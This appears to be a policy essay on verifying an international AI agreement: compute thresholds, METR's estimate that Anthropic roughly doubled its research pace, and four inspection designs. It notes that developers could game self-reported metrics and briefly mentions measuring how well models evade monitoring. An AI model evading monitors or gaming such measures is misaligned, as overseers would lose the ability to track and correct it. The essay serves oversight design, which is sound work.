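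How well this works depends on the limit. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |

A satellite could find the first site. The second would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A developer could also spread a run over many small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

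Outsiders can misjudge even a company they know well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that led all competitors at release. A rival government relying on such estimates could have wrongly accused Anthropic of exceeding a compute limit.

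His colleague Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the largest may have used more. backslashN's objection matters less for MIRI's limit, which is one hundredth of 10²⁶, but enforcing that limit means watching far more buildings.

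None of these methods shows how fast a company's research is going. A rival could try to judge that from the models the company releases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the speed-up beginning in April 2024. Epoch AI links the speed-up to the rise of reasoning models and a new emphasis in training. A score can show that the pace of progress has doubled, but not whether AI or people did the extra research.

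Public scores also arrive late. Suppose a company's best model normally gains 15 points a year on such an index and the pace doubles. After three months, its best model is less than 4 points above the old trend, while Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, spanned about 6 points, from 152 to 158. If the company also waits six months before releasing a model, outsiders have no firm evidence of the speedup for nine months. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace.

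### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic let it examine internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

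They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Their benchmark estimates varied with the method:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Its 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

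METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A government counting Anthropic's chips could therefore have missed the speed-up.

The public cannot properly check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the inspectors worked for an agency that had a rival government as a member. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle a dispute.

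### What exactly has to double

An agreement could impose duties once AI doubles the pace of AI research, but "pace" can mean several things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how these meanings differ. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, and the compute for experiments stays the same, researchers must do nine times as much work (three squared).

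| Rule in the agreement | Researchers' output | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output doubles | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Improvement in methods doubles | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall progress doubles | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Cotra's estimate for the last row is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after accounting for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times. The three rules in the table would therefore take effect at very different times, and a rule about researchers' output would have applied to Anthropic well before one about overall progress.

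The trigger also depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, does not require this calculation. The company passes its threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI.

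### A suspicion between two states

Suppose an agreement sets the threshold at a doubling of overall progress, plausibly caused by AI. Once a developer passes it, its government must let international monitors work there full time and must delay the next large training run until the monitors are satisfied. State A suspects that a developer in state B has passed the threshold. The developer's data look exactly like Anthropic's, with a best estimate of 1.9 and a wide range around it.

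#### Accusation by a state

State A has some public benchmark scores and the word of a former engineer at the company. It sends State B a clarification request, and five days later State B replies that progress has risen by a factor of 1.4, which is correct if the calculation includes other developers' models. State A cannot show that another method gives 1.9.

It could then demand a challenge inspection. With the CWC's team of 30, eight-hour shifts and 84-hour limit, inspectors would have about 840 working hours. METR's staff had roughly 1,100 at Anthropic, so the inspectors would have enough people. But they would have to learn in three and a half days what METR learned in eleven weeks from colleagues who wanted to help. They would also need the training records and internal test results, which B would cover up under managed access.

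If State A requests an inspection of a developer in State B, A bears most of the diplomatic consequences, and B can demand the same inspection of A's developers the next day. The developer in B risks exposing its secrets even if it has done nothing wrong. This design fails if A doesn't request an inspection, or if the inspectors leave without an answer. A five-day deadline does not help much with either problem. Adding the CWC's timetable for access, inspection and reporting brings the whole process to about six weeks. In that time, a developer working at double speed makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks at its old pace.

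#### A declared measurement

Each developer could instead calculate its own acceleration every three months and report it to the agency. The duties would begin automatically when the reported figure reached 2, so A would not have to accuse anyone. But a developer that reports honestly would delay its own next model while less honest competitors carry on.

Anthropic's 2026 statements suggest how a trigger based on the pace of AI research might work in practice. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had "not yet" doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the document was less certain and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section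 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic was more open than the law required, but still took about three months to move from "not yet" to yes. A developer facing a forced delay would have a strong reason to keep its figure at 1.97.

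Declaring the cause is even harder. When one of its models improved unusually fast earlier in the year, Anthropic attributed the improvement to human researchers, based on interviews with them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about the level of risk.

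A more objective measure might leave less room for argument. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, among other measures. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan objected that it ignores the second stage, in which the model learns from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's ability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model.

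The two measures also show different rates of progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the previous few years, while its models' abilities showed no comparable jump. OpenAI would have passed a threshold based on loss long ago, but might not have passed one based on ability scores at all. Kaplan would track several measures together, including how much AI speeds up research and how well models evade monitoring. This makes cheating harder but gives a developer more numbers to dispute.

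#### An independent panel

Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act contains a trigger of this kind. A panel of independent scientists can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for stricter rules. The panel must include facts and reasons in the alert. The European Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model. No member state has to accuse another, and the panel does not need proof to send an alert.

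In the scenario, an international panel would examine B's developer and would probably report, as METR did, a best guess of about 2 with a lot of uncertainty. State A would avoid a direct confrontation, but the burden would fall on the panel's members, who need continued access to the companies they judge. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between safety and other work. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed both facts, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work.

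An agreement could give a panel a legal right of access, so that no company could cancel part of the assessment, but it could not easily make A and B trust the panel. If the evidence stays secret, both have to accept a finding of 1.9 from people each may suspect of favouring the other. B could also shut the panel out, as North Korea did to the IAEA's inspectors in 1993. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas an international panel would have to refer the refusal to governments.

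Scher and Thiergart mention a possible way around the secrecy, which is to have an AI system that both states trust examine confidential material and report only the agreed result. They say this depends on favourable advances in the technology. It would work best for a question with a definite answer, such as how many operations a training run used. Experts at METR and Anthropic could not agree on a single reading of the evidence about research speed, so an AI system's answer to that question would also need a good deal of explanation.

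#### Yearly inspections without cause

Inspectors could visit every large developer once a year, much as parties to the CFE treaty inspected one another's bases under a quota. A state that suspected another of cheating would not need to say so, and the inspected state could not tell whether anyone suspected it.

Staffing would not be the main obstacle. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. METR's study took roughly half a person-year, so ten such studies would take about five experts working full-time for a year, fewer than a tenth of the OPCW's inspectors. These experts would need rare skills and salaries high enough to keep them from joining the companies. Every developer, including those far below the threshold, would have to reveal some of its methods each year.

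The delay is more serious. If a developer doubles its pace at a random moment between visits, it works at double speed until the next visit, which is on average half an interval away.

| Interval between visits | Average wait | Progress at the old pace during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three months | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| One month | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Instead of visiting every month, inspectors could be stationed on site permanently. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will voluntarily place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would check how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the compute is used. An agreement could make this permanent arrangement compulsory, so that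 no state would have to accuse another to get an inspection and most of the wait for inspectors would be eliminated.

Inspectors based at known companies would still miss a secret government project. Investigating one would require the agency to follow up on a tip or a state to demand a challenge inspection.

#### The four designs compared

| Design | Who bears most of the cost | Likely result in the scenario | Main way it fails |
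|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation by a state | The accuser | B answers 1.4, or A never asks | Silence, or an inconclusive inspection |
| Declared measurement | The honest developer | A figure just under 2 | Favourable choice of method |
| Independent panel | The panel and the developers it studies | About 2, very uncertain | No access, or no trust in secret evidence |
| Yearly inspections | All large developers | About 2, several months late | Delay, and projects nobody declared |

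None of the designs prevents disputes over whether an estimate of 1.9 is close enough to 2. The agreement could avoid some of these disputes by phasing in the duties. For example, outside monitors might arrive when the estimate reaches 1.3, and a delay might begin only when it reaches 2. A developer would then lose less by admitting that it had reached 1.3, and the monitors would already be inside when the estimate neared 2.

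### Why states might hold back again

Under the CWC, a government considering whether to demand an inspection usually has its own defence laboratories to protect. In an AI agreement the conflict of interest would be much worse, because any state able to judge another's progress would probably be developing advanced AI itself. If the United States or China demanded an inspection of the other, it could face a demand in return within hours. Few neutral states would have the expertise to make the request instead.

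AI companies' secrets are also unusually easy to carry away. An inspector at a chemical plant may learn something useful about a production process, but a competitor still has to build the plant. A better training method may fit in a few sentences, and a rival that already has the chips could try it the same week. Baker thinks governments could reduce such worries to a level they accepted in nuclear arms control, provided researchers develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them. But his argument is about chips, and inspectors measuring the pace of research would have to look at the research itself.

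An accuser could also expect an ambiguous result, because a benchmark trend has several innocent explanations. The accuser might also be further ahead than the accused. In November 2026 the best public evidence that any developer had passed such a threshold concerned an American company, partly because that company had given METR access and published its own numbers. If an agreement had existed, China could have made a stronger case against the United States than the United States could against China. Other companies may have concluded that openness makes them easier to accuse.

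Governments would also have other options. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it can tighten those limits without proving anything to an international council.

### Why AI might be different

The main reason to expect states to be less reluctant to request inspections under an AI agreement is that more is at stake. A few hundred undeclared chemical bombs can kill many people, but they do not threaten the survival of a major power. Cotra writes that if AI's effect on research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though METR's study does not forecast this. A government that took the possibility seriously would worry more about a rival's secret lead than about diplomatic awkwardness.

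When there are few rivals, each also has less reason to stay silent in the hope that another will request an inspection. If two AI powers equally shared the 965 points from the earlier free-riding example, each would gain more than 480, far more than the 40 it would lose by requesting an inspection, and neither could leave the request to someone else.

The speed of AI development could make a state either more or less likely to demand an inspection. A state may demand one early because within a few months its rival could be too far ahead to restrain. But a government that thinks six weeks is too long to wait may skip the procedure and sabotage a data centre instead. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France launched missile strikes against Syria's chemical weapons programme instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

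The United States is willing to accuse Chinese AI companies in public. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

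This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The agencies used no treaty procedure, because none covers distillation. They also did not request an inspection, so they did not have to open any American laboratory in return. American companies can look for distillation in the records of their own services, much as Ukraine could collect a grenade from its own trench, but they have no comparable records of how fast a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou is working. The United States also openly accused Iran and Sudan and imposed sanctions, but never requested an inspection of either.

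A government asking for access to a rival's AI developer, and offering access to its own in return, would be a better indication. If an agreement placed monitors inside the known companies from the start, governments would need to make such requests only for hidden projects. In those cases, the accuser would have the least evidence and the suspected state would have the strongest reason to refuse.
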